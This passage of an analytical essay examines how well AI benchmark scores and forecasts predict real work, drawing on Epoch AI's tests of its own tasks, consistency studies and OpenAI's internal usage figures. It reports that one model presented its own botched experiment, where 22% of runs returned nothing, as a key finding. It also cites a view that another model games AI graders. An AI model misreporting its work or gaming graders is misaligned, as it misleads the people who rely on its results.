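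The respondents weren't typical either. AI Digest found them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Nearly three-quarters claimed some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They probably followed benchmark news more closely than the Institute's panels, which may be why their forecasts were better. But the two groups answered different questions in different years, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from skill and how much from the difficulty of the questions.

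Other forecasts have been too high. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best score was 74.5%. AI Futures Project, whose staff helped write the scenario, estimates in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over 18 months superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Both findings can be right, because Todd's period includes the jumps of 2026 and the scenario's grades don't.

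Judging year-end forecasts early also biases the results toward finding them too low, because a new record can prove that at any time, while a forecast that is too high cannot be proved wrong until the deadline. Every forecast for 2026 described here has been judged early, and almost all of the news has been about forecasts that AI has already exceeded. The AI 2026 survey should give a fairer picture because its answers will not be scored until the year is over.

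Even accurate forecasts of benchmark scores are little evidence that a forecaster is right about when AI will do people's jobs. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people expect benchmark scores to rise sharply but think replacing workers will take decades, and the 2025 results gave no reason to prefer earlier or later timelines.

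## Epoch's own work as a test: high scores and unmet standards

An employer can find out what benchmark scores imply about a job by giving AI models some of the company's own work and holding the results to the standard it sets for employees. Epoch AI did this in October and November 2026. In the second round, none of six recent models met that standard on any task, though two of them are tied for first on Epoch's capabilities index.

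### A new hire's context and one attempt

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job, and AI failed all of the tasks. One was to analyse some data and write an article about the results. Claude Opus 4.5's article looked fine at first, but it had so many problems with style and accuracy that Ho would rather have started again. In forecasts published by Epoch, he gave AI a 5% chance of writing an article he would use by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029. He gave it a 10% chance of being able to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter by the end of 2026. An OpenAI browser agent had trouble with the footnotes when he tried this task. Unlike most predictions about jobs, these have a clear test, which is whether Ho finds the work good enough to use.

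The October round was larger. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models got about the same context as a new employee, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt with no human help.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to a model. They count 65% as a failure because Epoch would have rejected such work from an employee or sent it back for revision.

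*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results, again graded by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 averaged 82% but had a Pass@1 of zero. As on Harvey's legal benchmark, a few missed criteria can fail a task even when the average is high, so neither the 82% nor the zero shows how close models are to the standard.

### What went wrong

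On research tasks, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. That preference makes it harder to fix the other faults by having a model review its own drafts, as the agents on the Remote Labor Index did from July.

In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In a design task in the same round, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still crammed far too much into one graph. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

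Other tests of research show a similar weakness. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using computing time worth thousands of dollars. In another study, 936 AI agents each published a piece of research, and the organisers compared the results blind with recent human preprints. The agents' work scored higher on rigour and clarity, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, but only 20% of it introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. A rubric with several criteria for rigour and one for novelty could score the agents higher on average, even though novelty is the main reason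 to publish a paper.

Of Epoch's own tasks, AI did best at analysing a data centre. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on this task, but not the level Epoch expects of its staff. As with the accountants, whether AI has matched people depends on which people one means. A firm can accept less from a contractor if an employee will check and finish the work, and it could use AI in the same way. Contractors may therefore face competition from AI well before the employees who supervise them.

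### Two models with the same index score

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index. Zvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra matches it. On the day Hong's results came out, OpenAI published comparisons that favoured its own model, as IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

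| Test | Who or what grades the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | Combines many benchmarks | Roughly equal |
| Agents' Last Exam, partial credit | Mostly scripts | GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | Panel of AI judges | GPT-6.2 Astra passes more than twice as often |
| Epoch's own work | Epoch's staff | Fable 5.2 17 points ahead |

GPT-6.2 Astra's lead on Agents' Last Exam is less certain than it looks, because its score covers all 122 tasks and Fable 5.2's covers only 113. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the tests graded by software but trails on those graded by people. Zvi thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He also quotes Every, a 30-person company that tries new models on its own writing, design and programming, where nobody who tested GPT-6.2 Astra switched back to it. Zvi's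 explanation is plausible, but four tests are too few to establish it, and the tests differ as much in the kind of work as in who or what grades it.

The index's formula typically misses a single score by about 10 percentage points. If the errors for two models are independent, the difference between their scores is typically off by about 14 points, so the 17-point gap at Epoch between equally ranked models is fairly ordinary. The index can predict roughly how well a new generation of models will do on many tests and still be a poor guide to which model will do one employer's work.

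### How far Epoch's result applies

Epoch is a small research organisation with a particular house style, and the people who set the standard also graded the work. Nobody is better qualified to judge whether Epoch would accept it. But the result is much weaker evidence about other employers, because Epoch's standards may be unusually high and its staff may be unusually quick to notice faults typical of AI.

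There are also few tasks, with only 11 in the October round. If a model's scores varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 6 points. The difference between two models would have a standard error of up to 8.5 points, so a gap of 17 points would be only about twice that. A model that fails all 11 tasks could still meet the standard on as many as 24% of similar tasks, at the 95% confidence level.

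Hong and colleagues had also taken chart-making out of the test because Fable 5.1 made an acceptable basic chart in one try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that task. Removing it is sensible for a test meant to measure progress, but it makes it more likely that models will fail every task that remains. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that AI masters, models could go on failing the whole test while doing more and more of Epoch's work.

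An employee's first draft might not meet every criterion either. In METR's study, maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written fixes. A new hire at Epoch would presumably ask questions and get comments before anyone gave the work a final grade.

### What self-contained tasks leave out

Before these tests, in February 2026, Epoch AI reviewed three benchmarks: the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. It expected progress on them to correlate with real usefulness, but thought that even very high scores wouldn't mean AI could do whole jobs. On all three, the AI receives one fixed request, works alone and submits one set of results. In an office, a client may not know what they want until they see a draft, and much of the skill is in finding out what they want.

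GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the files that the task requires, so someone has already decided what is relevant. This is fairly realistic for a freelancer but much less so for an employee, who has to manage many files and tasks at once. APEX-Agents adds duplicates and half-finished work from unrelated projects. None of the three includes a company's wider policies or strategy, and their makers removed confidential and personal details, which may have made the data simpler than a firm's real records.

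Epoch's own test includes some of the work that benchmarks leave out. The models had to gather context and work out a house style from examples, and they did worse on such open-ended work than on coding and data analysis. But they had only one attempt and could not ask anyone questions, so the test, like the benchmarks, leaves out conversation. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. Feedback might have fixed some of the failed work, but giving it would have taken an employee's time.

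Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, judges Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing. He adds that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs.

### Right once and right every time

A job also requires getting the same kind of thing right repeatedly. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google measured this with *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question, they averaged 86%.

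A small error rate can produce a drop of this size. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would answer all five versions of a question correctly 86% of the time. If it answered one question each working day, it would get through 20 days without a mistake only 54% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. They built their exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on a random set of easy questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The result is therefore more worrying for work with floor plans or charts than for work with contracts.

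Consistency is much worse on longer tasks, as GPT-6 Astra's Pass^4 on APEX-Agents showed. The same model came first on ShellBench, which tests everyday tasks involving emails, calendars and bills, but it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. OpenAI reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis.

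An AI can beat a person on average and still do worse in its worst cases, because average accuracy measures how often mistakes happen, not what they cost. Suppose a clerk processes 1,000 invoices and makes 50 mistakes, of which 49 cost $100 each and one costs $5,000. An AI processing the same invoices makes 20 mistakes, of which 14 cost $100 each and six cost $5,000 each. The AI is 98% accurate and the clerk is 95% accurate, but the AI's mistakes cost $31,400 in total, compared with $9,900 for the clerk's.

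Real agents make mistakes that few people would. On ShellBench, they failed to allow for collecting a child from school in 79.5% of cases and recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3%. About 10% of the attempts that produced the right result broke at least one safety requirement along the way, so a benchmark that checked only the result would have counted them as successes.

### Arranging work around what AI does well

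Even so, employers don't have to wait until AI can do a whole job reliably, because they can give it the parts it does well and have people do the rest. Epoch likewise argued in its February review that if AI mastered the three benchmarks, people would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

Whether unreliable AI is useful depends heavily on how easily someone can spot its failures, which a success rate doesn't measure. Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart for Epoch only most of the time, but that is enough, since a person can see at a glance whether a chart will do and ask for another if it won't. To catch the mistake in GPT-6 Astra's experiment, however, someone would have to look into the runs that returned no answer instead of trusting the write-up.

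OpenAI provides the most detailed workplace figures, from its own researchers. In October 2026, it estimated that agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that run its models. Researchers still used the agents heavily. At list prices, the median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day, and use at the 90th percentile $23,000. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

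These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has little value until it can take over a task completely. Hong and colleagues come close to that view when they suggest that AI's economic impact lags behind its benchmark scores because 65% isn't enough. They accept that such work can be helpful, though a person must find and fix each mistake. AI could bring modest savings while people still check everything, and larger savings once they can stop.

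But OpenAI's figures show how much its researchers use and like the agents, not how much more they produce. The company sells these agents, the prices are not what it pays for its own use, and people can offer a hypothetical sacrifice without having to make it. Its staff are also better able than most workers to notice when an agent has gone wrong. METR's randomised experiment measured output, but it covered a single programming task and nobody worked without AI. A stronger test would randomly assign teams in ordinary firms to work with or without agents, then compare how much work their clients accept, taking into account the hours spent checking and fixing it.

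OpenAI still describes people as central to its research. Its researchers' documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, through new hires and existing staff who moved into the area. This is only weak evidence that firms will move people to other work as AI improves, because growth picked up after a security incident in July that gave OpenAI a separate reason to put more people on safety.
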